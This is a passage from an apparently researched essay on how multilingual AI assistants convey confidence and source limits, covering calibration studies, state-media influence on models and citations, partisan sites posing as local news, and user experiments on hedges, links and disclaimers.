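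### Written percentages and worded hedges

A model can also have a low calibration error because it answers poorly and reports low confidence. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, Llama 3 had an ECE of 4.6 points in English, 28.3 in Hindi and 8.2 in Yoruba. The model got only 27.4% of the four-option Yoruba questions right, barely better than guessing, and its confidence was suitably low. That confidence was slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in Yoruba (AUROC 0.58) than in Hindi (0.62). A company that published only calibration errors could present its Yoruba results as a success.

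The gap persists on open general-knowledge questions, where the ECE of Llama 3's stated confidence was 26.9 points in English and averaged 41.1 in the other languages. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) found that Aya-13B gave sensible confidence scores in well-resourced languages but repeated the same number, such as 0.8, for almost every question in less-resourced ones.

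An assistant could state its confidence in words rather than numbers, as OpenAI's Model Spec prefers. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared the two approaches in seven languages, including Hindi, using 23 versions of open models. On multiple-choice questions, written percentages had the worst calibration of all the signals tested, and the models tended to pick multiples of five. Hedges such as "probably" did better, which gives some support to OpenAI's preference. But they were still far from reliable, with an expected calibration error of about 49 points when a smaller group of models answered questions without answer options. Scoring the hedges also required people to judge what each phrase meant, and those judgements differed between languages.

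English had the best calibration in this study, although its lead over French was not statistically significant. For discrimination, however, English was not significantly ahead of Hindi. Together with the small Hindi gap for gpt-6-luna, this suggests that confidence in Hindi may be nearly as informative as in English, at least for some models and tasks. No comparable result supports this for Yoruba or Wolof, where an assistant is also more likely to find little evidence.

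### Repairs that can change the ranking

To make a model abstain at better moments, a developer needs a signal that ranks the answers differently. Feng and colleagues get one by having the model criticise its own answer in other languages. The model answers the question, then writes a paragraph of feedback in each of three languages, which a program picks for their similarity to the user's language in features such as grammar, sound and geography. The model then uses the feedback to decide whether its answer was true, and abstains if it decides it was not.

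The researchers scored each method by how often the model withheld wrong answers and kept right ones. With GPT-4, on exam questions in seven less-resourced South Asian languages, feedback in related languages scored 67.8%, compared with 63.1% for random languages, 61.7% for English and 61.3% for the language of the question. For questions in well-resourced languages, feedback in related languages and in English scored almost the same. These scores need careful interpretation because a model that would get 70 of 100 questions wrong can score 70% by declining all of them.

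Some of the feedback is wrong. *CausalAbstain* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) tries to filter it by having the model judge its answer three times without feedback and three times with feedback in each language. If the feedback changes the verdicts less than the original verdicts differ from a coin toss, the method ignores it. Otherwise, it takes a majority vote of all the feedback-based verdicts across every language. This beat the existing methods in four of six combinations of model and test, but for GPT-4o it added only 1.3 points on one test and 2.4 on the other, and it needed many more calls to the model.

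*MKA* (Duwal, 2025) uses agreement between answers in different languages instead. The system translates the question into six languages, asks the model in each, translates the answers back and selects the one most like the others. If the answers differ too much, the model abstains. Duwal reports improvements of 71.2% in Bengali and 15.5% in English, but a loss of 24.6% in Yoruba, possibly because the translation system was poor in that language.

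These percentages are less impressive than they look. The Bengali improvement is relative, from a score of 0.245 to 0.42 on 200 questions, and it compares the best model with the system against a different model without it. The scores are also calculated differently. The score without the system is plain accuracy, while the score with it is the share of questions that the model either answered correctly or was right to decline, multiplied by the share that it answered. Suppose a model would get 30 of 100 questions right without the system. With the system, it declines 40, of which it would have got 35 wrong, and answers the other 60, getting 25 right. Its score is (35 + 25)/100 × 0.6 = 0.36, a 20% improvement on 0.30, even though users receive five fewer correct answers.

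A language model processes text in a series of layers, and software normally reads its confidence from the last one. Zhou and colleagues found that for most languages other than English, layers shortly before the last gave better-calibrated confidence. They suspect that training mainly in English adapts the last layer to English. Their method, LACE, finds the layers that work better than the last one for each language and averages them.

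Unlike rescaling, this method can change the order of the answers. On multiple-choice questions it cut Llama 3's average ECE from 22.4 points to 6.0 and raised its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.73. Aya's ECE also fell, from 24.4 points to 11.4, but its AUROC didn't improve. The benefit was much smaller for open questions of general knowledge, where Llama 3's average ECE fell from 24.4 to 20.8 and its English ECE got worse. The method also requires access to the model's internal layers and a set of labelled questions in each language, so only the company that runs a closed model could use it on that model.

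### Confidence in a page about the wrong town

None of these experiments closely resembles the resident's question. Most of the models tested were open, and the commercial products sorted short requests rather than writing answers. ConfidenceBench, which Grimbly mentions, tests the confidence percentages stated by 15 frontier models, but it is in English. The exam questions mostly originated in English and have the same answer everywhere. Terranova and colleagues deliberately chose questions that require no cultural or regional knowledge.

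The tests also didn't give the models search results about the wrong place. An assistant may rightly be 95% sure that a page gives Lucknow's fee as 1,500 rupees. But if one town in ten charges the same as Lucknow, there is only about a 10% chance that Chandanpura does.

The repairs probably wouldn't catch this mistake. A model that reviews its answer in Nepali and Marathi still has only the page about Lucknow to check it against. Relying on agreement between languages could make answers about local facts worse. If a Hindi search finds the council's resolution and searches in five other languages find the page about Lucknow, the majority answer will be the wrong fee, with high confidence.

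A confidence percentage that took into account the page's town, publisher and date would summarise much the same facts as a coverage statement, but the resident couldn't tell from it which fact was the problem.

A developer could try to calibrate an assistant directly on local questions, but would need many such questions with verified answers. Yao and colleagues tested a statistical procedure for setting thresholds that would keep errors below 5% with 90% certainty. With 300 labelled requests per language, it succeeded in 63% of trials for Microsoft's product, 55% for Perplexity's and 11% for OpenAI's. For connection fees, each label might require a telephone call to a municipal office, and it would be out of date once the council changed the fee.

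## When local-language sources are the weaker evidence

On some questions about a place, more sources in the local language would make the answer worse, unlike the question of Chandanpura's connection fee, where the best evidence is in Hindi. In 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked chatbots in Mandarin how many people in Taiwan had signed a petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek put forward the claim that more than a third of the population had, citing the Mandarin site of Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), ChatGPT answered a similar question in English by warning that the numbers "appear to originate from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts".

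Suppose ChatGPT had added that all its sources were in English. A reader who took this as a fault might have looked for Mandarin reports and found Sputnik's. A rule that treats English sources as a defect carries this risk wherever a government controls the press or reliable coverage is scarce. Avoiding Mandarin sources wouldn't have been safe either. Microsoft's Copilot answered NewsGuard's question with an article from AmigoNews.net, an English-language site in a network of fake news sites that the Chinese government reportedly controls.

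### Answers about China in Chinese and English

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues tested whether the language of a question changes how favourably a model describes a government. They asked GPT-3.5 in both Chinese and English about political leaders, institutions and systems, then translated the answers so that each pair was in one language. Nine research assistants chose the answer in each unlabelled pair that was more favourable to the Chinese government. They chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose it about half the time, as they would by guessing.

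Larger models showed a bigger difference. A language model judged the Chinese answer more favourable in 72.6% of pairs for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o, and in 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Questions from real users about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party gave similar results. These models are old, but the researchers report replicating the comparison with the newest models available when the paper came out.

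They attribute the difference mainly to training data. They compared the 189 million documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi's political thought. About 3.1 million of the CulturaX documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with this state material, 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

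To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, an open model that had seen little Chinese. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China is a democracy.

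This experiment shows cause and effect in one small model, but the evidence for commercial models is indirect because their makers don't disclose their training data. The ratings also measure how favourable an answer is, not whether it is right, and an English answer could be unfairly harsh. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their studies is decisive on its own, but argue that state control of the media best explains the results of all of them.

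The pattern extends beyond China, but not to every language. The researchers tested 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, the local-language answers were about as favourable as the English ones or slightly more critical. A Norwegian speaker therefore has no comparable reason to prefer answers in English.

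Disclosing the language of the sources can't reveal a slant that comes from training. Developers can try to remove slanted material before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering a model's Russian training data by topic and excluding websites that were blacklisted or under European Union sanctions. But only 12% of the matching documents in the Chinese study came from a known government or news site, so a list of publishers would miss most of the copies, as would a reader who checked the web address.

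Copies also distort any count of sources. A report changes the odds that a claim is true as follows:

odds after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if the claim is true) / (chance of the report if it is false)

Suppose an independent newspaper would print a certain claim 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. Its report triples the odds that the claim is true, and a second independent report triples them again. But if a government orders every newspaper to print the claim whether or not it is true, the reports are equally likely either way, so even ten of them don't change the odds. In that case, an assistant that wrote "I found ten Chinese newspaper reports" would be accurate, but the reader would learn nothing about whether the claim is true.

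### State media in search results

Assistants that search the web can also cite state media. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, examined records of real users' questions to such assistants. When people asked in a country's own language, 16.7% of the citations to that country's news outlets went to state-controlled ones, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. China and Russia account for most of the difference. Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations to Russian state media as questions in English.

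These figures are weaker evidence than the *Nature* experiments. People who write in Russian probably ask about different things from people who write in English, and Carragher warns that statistical claims from this dataset are "difficult to defend". State-controlled outlets also received about the share of citations expected from their web traffic, so the figures don't show that assistants seek out state media. Commercial outlets of similar size received only 61% of their expected share. One possible reason is that state-owned outlets often don't charge readers, as Waight and colleagues point out, so a search system can read their articles in full.

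Governments publish in English too. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a collection of 118 million state media articles in 114 languages. Among the state media pages in English-language web collections, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. When models searched state media written for foreign audiences, their answers varied more across languages. An English source on a disputed event may therefore come from one of the governments involved.

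### NewsGuard's audit in seven languages

NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025) is an early comparison of chatbots across languages. It tested ten, including ChatGPT-4o, Claude and Grok-2, on false stories then in the news. The failure rate was above 50% in both Russian and Chinese. The chatbots also made more false claims in Spanish than in English, but NewsGuard does not list French, German or Italian among the languages with worse results.

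NewsGuard blamed "lower-quality sources and state-controlled narratives" for the results in Russian and Chinese. State control is a less obvious explanation for Spanish, since people speak it in many countries with very different media. The failure rate also isn't the share of answers that misled someone, because it counts refusals to answer, and declining to discuss a rumour would do little harm.

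The models in that audit are long out of date. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. All the questions were in English, so the test can't show whether the gap between English and Russian or Chinese has closed.

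### Kremlin-linked sites and missing coverage

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, in 33% of answers to relevant questions. NewsGuard argued that the network was "grooming" the models by flooding the web with text that they would learn from in training or find in searches. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested a different explanation, that chatbots cite these sites when more reliable sources haven't covered the subject.

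On one day in April 2025, researchers gave 13 English prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times each from Manchester and from Bern, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Of those 34, 14 answered NewsGuard's very specific prompts and 20 answered the researchers' own prompts about details found only in Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. Prompts about broad claims that major news organisations had already debunked produced no Pravda citations.

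This fits the data-void explanation, but the sample is smaller than it looks because the 416 answers are mostly repeated responses to the same 13 prompts. The products also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Almost all the Pravda citations came from Copilot, so it must have cited the network in roughly a third of its 104 answers.

The researchers criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, not publishing the full set, and counting answers that flagged a claim as false together with those that repeated it. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends leading prompts on the grounds that real users bring assumptions and some are propagandists. NewsGuard also expects later replications to differ, because it tests claims while they are spreading and chatbots improve once fact-checks appear. That could explain part of the drop from 33% to 5%, since the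 second test was a month later.

An article on the national security website Lawfare takes the opposite view of intent, arguing that state-backed outlets imitate legitimate media, often mainly to infect AI models. Both explanations can be true, because someone can deliberately publish falsehoods and still succeed only where coverage is thin. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the Pravda network works this way, since it mass-translates pro-Kremlin material on all subjects instead of concentrating on neglected ones.

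The dispute over intent makes little difference to what an assistant should tell users. Of the 30 answers that cited Pravda sites without using them to support a false claim, only one explicitly identified such a site as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports". The most useful notice would tell users that the only detailed source belongs to a pro-Kremlin network and that no independent report confirms it. Saying whether the source is in English or Russian would add very little. All 13 prompts were in English, so a shortage of reliable reporting can distort answers even in the language with the most text online.

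### American sites posing as local news

Sources can also mislead when they are in the right language and seem to come from the right place. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes an audit by NewsGuard analysts, published in *Politico* that September. The audit examined sites that look like local newspapers but belong to political networks. Seven chatbots answered election questions involving 12 such sites. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of the sites, and only one identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source the text named.

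The rate ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, possibly because the left-leaning networks published more often. The questions involved particular sites, so the total is a poor guide to how often ordinary election questions lead to those sites. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its ratings of news sources inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

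NPR's reporting found something similar. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) summarises a test in which ChatGPT cited a network of sites posing as local news in 19 answers, about half the total. When asked which candidates in Michigan's 4th congressional district care about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, a site with 16 stories, all about McCann. NPR could not find out who runs it. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so an assistant can do better.

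A coverage statement that counted the *Beacon* as a local source would have made the answer look stronger, but a publication's language and apparent location don't show who controls it.

### What only local sources can settle

None of this helps someone who needs the voter registration deadline in that same Michigan district. They need the election authority's current date, not national news coverage. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) relays NPR's account of a study of seven chatbots, in which 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter. Claude gave deadlines for the Michigan district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

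Official sources remain necessary even where the press isn't free. A Chinese city's transport department, for example, is the right source for a bus fare. A public body has authority over its own rules, but it has an interest in how its conduct is described. Chandanpura's council resolution is excellent evidence of the connection fee, but it does little to show that clerks never ask for more.

Medical advice can also depend on place. Countries differ in which vaccines they recommend for children and at what age, so a parent who relies on a good English page about another country's schedule could miss a dose. Waight and colleagues looked briefly at 41 vaccine schedules and concluded that public health authorities can shape models' answers much as state media do, especially in languages used mostly in one country. For vaccine schedules, that government influence is probably welcome.

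Small events, such as the village incidents behind many of the Hindi errors in the BBC test, often go unreported in the foreign press. Local reporting is also sometimes the only check on a false source. The *Juneau Independent*, a local news outlet in Alaska, identified the political organisations behind two of the state's new "news" sites. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about conspiracy theories whose only correction was in Turkish. An assistant that distrusted Turkish sources because of Turkey's restrictions on the press would have rejected that correction.

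### A notice for each kind of question

A missing local-language source matters more when the answer varies by place and people there can publish freely and reliably. Where they can't, an assistant needs to treat official rules separately from disputed events.

| Does place change the answer? | Local publishing | Example | What a fair notice would contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Free and reliable | How a painkiller works, asked in Japanese | Nothing about language or place |
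| No | Controlled or unreliable | How a vaccine works, asked in Tigrinya | Nothing about English sources, but the publisher of any doubtful page the answer relies on |
| Yes | Free and reliable | Why a Norwegian town closed a school | Whether the search found a source from the town and, if not, where to ask |
| Yes, for a rule or service | Controlled or unreliable | A bus fare in a Chinese city | The official source and its date, or the fact that the search did not find one |
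| Yes, for a disputed event or official conduct | Controlled or unreliable | Who was to blame for a factory fire | Who controls each source, and what independent sources in any language report |

None of these notices treats the use of English as a fault in itself. Even when the answer is the same everywhere, sources in two languages may disagree, as they did about the share of merchant seafarers who are Indian. The assistant should then give both figures and their sources.

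Press freedom makes little difference to the notice an assistant gives about rules and services. An assistant can report that it found no page from Chandanpura municipality without judging Indian journalism. For disputed events, it does have to judge the press. A fair notice about the factory fire might read: "The three Chinese reports I found are from state-controlled newspapers and blame the owner. I found no independent report."

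To write this, the assistant needs to know who controls each outlet. State Media Monitor, a list that researchers compile by hand, would help with established ones. Carragher used it to label 298 news sites in 80 countries as state-controlled. In Carragher's data, press freedom tends to be lower in countries where state-controlled outlets have a larger share of news traffic, and higher where independent public broadcasters do. A label such as "government-funded" would cast the same suspicion on both kinds of outlet, though public funding alone is not a warning sign.

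Such lists will miss new sites like the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, and copies of state articles on other websites. The assistant can still report that it couldn't find out who runs a site. ChatGPT didn't tell its readers even that much about the *Beacon*. Users can also check facts about ownership more easily than a reliability score from a company that sells ratings, and such facts are less insulting than a general warning about their country's press or language.

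The notice also has to come before the claim it qualifies. NPR and NewsGuard asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France in 2025 had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

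## What people do when an answer admits its limits

Suppose the assistant tells the resident of Chandanpura that its figure of 1,500 rupees comes from a page about Lucknow. The resident may call the municipal office, ignore the notice and pay, or give up on the figure. Giving up on it makes sense if Chandanpura charges a different amount, but the resident loses a correct answer if the charge is the same. A useful notice has to reduce reliance on wrong answers more than on right ones. Many experiments measure only trust, which can fall equally for right and wrong answers.

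In the earlier example of a detector, 74 of every 100 answers with a warning were correct. Suppose the warning cuts the share of people who act on a wrong answer from 70% to 50%, and the share who act on a right one from 80% to 70%. For every 100 warnings, about five fewer people act on a wrong answer and about seven fewer act on a right one. The warning is worthwhile only if acting on a wrong answer does at least 1.4 times as much harm as abandoning a right one. That is probably true of a tax deadline, especially if the people who abandon the answer lose only the time it takes to make a phone call.

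### Hedges, percentages and disclaimers

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how 404 people responded to expressions of uncertainty in answers to medical questions. These expressions, particularly those in the first person, made people less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to answer correctly themselves.

Other findings are less encouraging. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports earlier research in which hedging made people less confident and less willing to accept answers, but no more accurate. It also describes work by Zhang and colleagues in which people struggled with the same cases that the AI was unsure about, so their decisions did not improve. A newcomer to Chandanpura would also struggle with the questions the AI was unsure about.

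Even signs of high confidence can make people wary. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Highlighting low-confidence passages in orange reduced trust. Trust also fell, though by less, when high-confidence passages were marked in green as well. People who saw highlighting clicked less and spent less time on the answers, whereas a warning is meant to make them check more carefully. However, the highlighted answers apparently had no source links, so there may have been little to check.

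*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a disclaimer and highlighting on numerical estimates, among other tasks. A common measure for such tasks is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

If the resident first guesses 800 rupees, sees the model's figure of 1,500 and settles on 1,150, the weight is 350/700, or 0.5. With either the disclaimer or the highlighting, fewer people had a weight close to 1, meaning fewer simply adopted the model's figure. This improves their answers only when the figure is wrong. According to the paper, an intervention that works on one task may not work on another.

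People also act on confidence figures that carry no information. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people whether to use an AI system's verdicts on factual claims or do more research. Each verdict came with a certainty percentage, but the researchers balanced the claims so that high-certainty and low-certainty verdicts were right equally often. Participants still used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones. If an assistant's percentages in Yoruba are as uninformative as those of the open models tested on African languages, its users will probably act on them anyway.

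General disclaimers seem to change attitudes more than judgement. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared the warning quoted in their title with a series of cards, each explaining one risk of AI with an example from a health conversation. Among 500 American adults, average trust on a five-point scale was 3.13 with the warning alone and 2.73 with the cards. Cards that presented the risks as specific to health lowered trust more than general ones. But people who had read the cards felt no more confident about when to rely on AI. Their average confidence was 3.85, against 3.97 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

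That experiment did not test whether people rejected bad advice, so we don't know whether the drop in trust was justified. The cards reduced trust most among people who knew least about AI, who were the most trusting without the cards. This is a reason to teach users about AI's limits in general. But no assistant could make someone read several cards before every answer about a connection fee, and ordinary disclaimers leave plenty of trust intact. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), people rated their trust in passages of advice at 3.94 out of 5 on average, across several kinds of disclaimer.

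### Links and the people who open them

In experiments, source links have the best record of helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. A fictional assistant called Theta answered each question, sometimes with an explanation, links to three sources, or both. Half of its answers were wrong. The table shows how often people agreed with Theta.

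| What came with the answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When Theta gave no links or explanation, people agreed with its wrong answers more than its right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding links to these answers raised agreement when Theta was right and lowered it by ten points when it was wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement in both cases. Real assistants nearly always explain their answers, and links made much less difference when an answer came with an explanation. They raised agreement by 1.7 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 5.9 when it was wrong, and more than three-quarters of people still accepted the wrong answer.

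The links in this experiment led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, so anyone who opened one had a good chance of spotting the mistake. But in Chandanpura, the link leads to a page about Lucknow that confirms the figure of 1,500 rupees. The resident has to notice that the page is about another town unless the assistant says so.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened the links, and only 45 did so every time. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they had opened a link and 24.2% if they hadn't, though careful people may be more likely both to open links and to answer correctly. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people opened links between 7% and 28% of the time, with the lowest rate for questions about health.

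Links affect readers even when they don't open them. Li and Aral found that references raised trust in AI answers just as much when the links were broken or invented as when they worked. In the experiment with Theta, some people took a lack of links as a warning, and 29 said they had gone against Theta's answer for that reason. These reactions could affect some languages more than others. On the same three mental health questions, Nguyen and colleagues counted an average of 12.3 sources per answer in English and 9.2 in the other six languages, with the fewest in Twi.

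People check far more when the evidence is on the same screen. Warren and colleagues let participants open two evidence documents inside the page instead of sending them to other websites. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim they judged, and only three never opened any. Participants used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the incorrect ones. But they were paid to check claims, and every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents improved their decisions.

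The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants tried to guess a document's reliability from its style or use of statistics. For a local question, the source's name matters most. An assistant could quote the sentence that gives the fee, with the page's town and date, so that the resident would see "Lucknow" without opening the page.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied records of real conversations, in which users had no instructions from a researcher. They analysed 368,644 replies to AI answers containing a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model classified 28.7% of the replies as asking for support or disputing the answer. In the other 71.3%, the user carried on without doing either. The assistants mentioned research, experts or some other outside authority in 31.9% of answers but gave a written web address in only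 1.33%, although some links may not have survived in the saved records.

These conversations were in English, and many came from users who had chosen to publish them. The records don't include clicks or searches elsewhere, so they can't show how many people checked for themselves. Answers that expressed uncertainty were slightly more likely to prompt a question than an objection. A resident who asks "Are you sure?" is asking the same assistant, which may well consult the same page about Lucknow.

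### Showing people what is missing

WikiGap, the browser extension for Wikipedia readers, displays the missing facts instead of a warning. Wang and colleagues tested it with 21 people, including eight students from the course in which the project began. Each person took two ten-question quizzes about dishes such as paella and the Ethiopian flatbread injera, and could consult the English, French, Russian and Chinese articles throughout. They used WikiGap in one quiz, and in the other they had Wikipedia's usual links between languages and a browser that could translate the pages.

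Participants answered 91% of the questions correctly in an average of 12.4 minutes with WikiGap, compared with 73% in 20.8 minutes without it. The test strongly favoured WikiGap because the researchers wrote the quizzes from facts that the extension displayed. The results show that people use missing facts when they are shown them, but not that WikiGap would have the facts they need.

The extension also changed what some people believed about Wikipedia. Several had assumed that all editions contained the same information, and some said they would look at other languages in future. But two of the 21 trusted Wikipedia less afterwards. One planned to rely more on AI tools, which they thought had "all the information in one place". Learning about a gap in one source can evidently lead people to rely on another that has the same gap but doesn't show it.

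Participants had the articles open during the quizzes, so the scores don't show what they remembered. The quizzes also didn't test whether readers would spot a false fact, such as the misdated claim about Empress Cixi and Peking duck. One participant trusted facts more when their language matched the dish's country of origin. That habit is reasonable for recipes, but on a disputed event in Taiwan it could lead a reader to trust Mandarin-language state media.

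The equivalent for the resident of Chandanpura would be an answer that quoted the fee from a Hindi page beside the fee from the English page. They could compare the two immediately, whereas a notice that both sources are in English leaves them to find the Hindi page themselves. But if the fee appears only on a notice board, the most an assistant can do is say that it found nothing from the town and give the office's telephone number. None of these experiments compared showing people missing facts with warning them that facts were missing.

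### The same hedge in two languages

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) gives companies good reason not to write one warning in English and translate it into every other language. The participants were 45 speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. Each person saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in their other language. For each question, they saw only the opening words of the AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up.

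Because the same people judged both languages, the results can't be due to one country having more trusting people than another. In Japanese, they relied on hedged answers significantly more often than they did in English. In French and German, there was no significant difference for hedges. Answers with confident wording produced this pattern:

| Language | Share of confident openings that people relied on |
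|---|---|
| Japanese | 78.9% |
| English (average of all three groups) | 66.3% |
| German | 61.9% |
| French | 54.5% |

Japanese speakers hedge more in ordinary speech, so a phrase that signals real doubt in English may sound normal in Japanese. The models had partly learned this pattern. When asked to state its certainty, GPT-4o used weak expressions in 59% of its Japanese answers and about 4% of its English ones. Japanese speakers discounted the hedges, so the higher count did not mean they were better protected.

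Rathi and colleagues also measured how often confidently worded answers to exam questions were wrong. In answers collected in 2024 and early 2025, GPT-4o's error rate when it sounded confident was 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin, the highest of the five languages tested. The researchers left Mandarin out of the experiment with bilingual speakers because the models hardly ever hedged in it.

Multiplying the error rate by the share of people who relied on confident wording gives 7.5% for GPT-4o in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The researchers treat this as the risk of relying on a confident wrong answer. The estimate is rough because the error rates came from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography questions. People may also rely less on answers that are wrong. The estimate covers only confidently worded answers, so it doesn't show how often Japanese speakers are misled overall.

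A translator can translate "I'm not sure, but" accurately and still produce a weaker warning. Native speakers therefore need to write several versions in each language, and the company needs to test which one makes people check answers about as often as the English one does. Even within English, near-synonyms can have very different effects. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's". Every percentage is a multiple of four, so there were probably only about 25 responses per phrase, and the exact gaps are unreliable.

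A coverage statement such as "I found no page from Chandanpura municipality" should keep its meaning in translation better than a phrase that hints at a degree of doubt, because it reports a fact. This is a guess, since the bilingual experiment tested only the opening words of answers and did not include Hindi.

### The hundredth notice

Participants in these experiments typically spent 15 to 30 minutes on the task, but someone who uses an assistant every day could see the same notice hundreds of times. *Safety Nudges* (2026) is a study of a browser tool that warns people about risks while they use ChatGPT or Claude. It cites research showing that people who repeatedly see computer security warnings pay less and less attention to them and become less likely to follow them. The study calls for longer trials to find out whether useful chatbot warnings keep people's attention once the novelty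 wears off.

Users may plausibly learn to skip notices about English sources, but the evidence for this comes from a different kind of warning. Suppose 40% of people check the answer after their first notice, and each further notice reduces that share by a twentieth. After 30 more notices, fewer than 9% would check. If the assistant had shown the notice only when it found no source from the relevant place, they might have seen three more instead of 30, and 34% would still check. Attaching a notice to every Hindi answer with an English source could lead people to stop checking before they reach the answer about the connection fee.

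### A trial that would settle it

Nobody appears to have published a trial of source-language disclosure, in which some people are told what language the sources are in and others aren't. The closest experiments tested hedges, links, highlighting and general disclaimers, mostly on Americans using English. The audits of citations in other languages studied the answers, not the people reading them. A trial could randomly assign people to five groups, all of which would see the usual links.

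| Group | Sample notice |
|---|---|
| No notice | None |
| General disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes." |
| Source language | "Both sources for this answer are in English." |
| Coverage | "I found no page from this town. The nearest match is about Lucknow." |
| Confidence | "I'm not sure about this figure." |

Including a group that sees a general disclaimer would test whether the content of a notice matters, since any extra sentence might make people more careful. On questions with a usable local page, a sixth group could see a passage from that page, to compare showing people the missing content with warning them that it is missing.

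Hindi, Japanese and Yoruba would be good languages to use. Japanese has plenty of online text, but its readers discount hedges, while Yoruba has little text and poor confidence scores. Some participants in India and Nigeria should ask in English, to separate the effect of language from the effect of place. Native speakers would write the notices in each language.

The questions would concern fees, opening hours and deadlines in districts near the participants' homes, so that some people could use what they already knew. Researchers would confirm each answer with the responsible office just before the trial. Half of the assistant's answers would be right and half wrong. Both halves would include some answers based on English sources and some based on local-language ones. Otherwise, participants would soon learn to treat English sources as a sign of a wrong answer. Each notice would have to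 be accurate for the answer it accompanied.

Participants could use the answer, open the sources, send a question to a simulated municipal office and wait a few minutes for the reply, or give up. They would earn money for a correct final answer, which would make checking worthwhile but not free. The main outcome would be how selectively the notice worked:

selectivity = fall in use of wrong answers − fall in use of right answers

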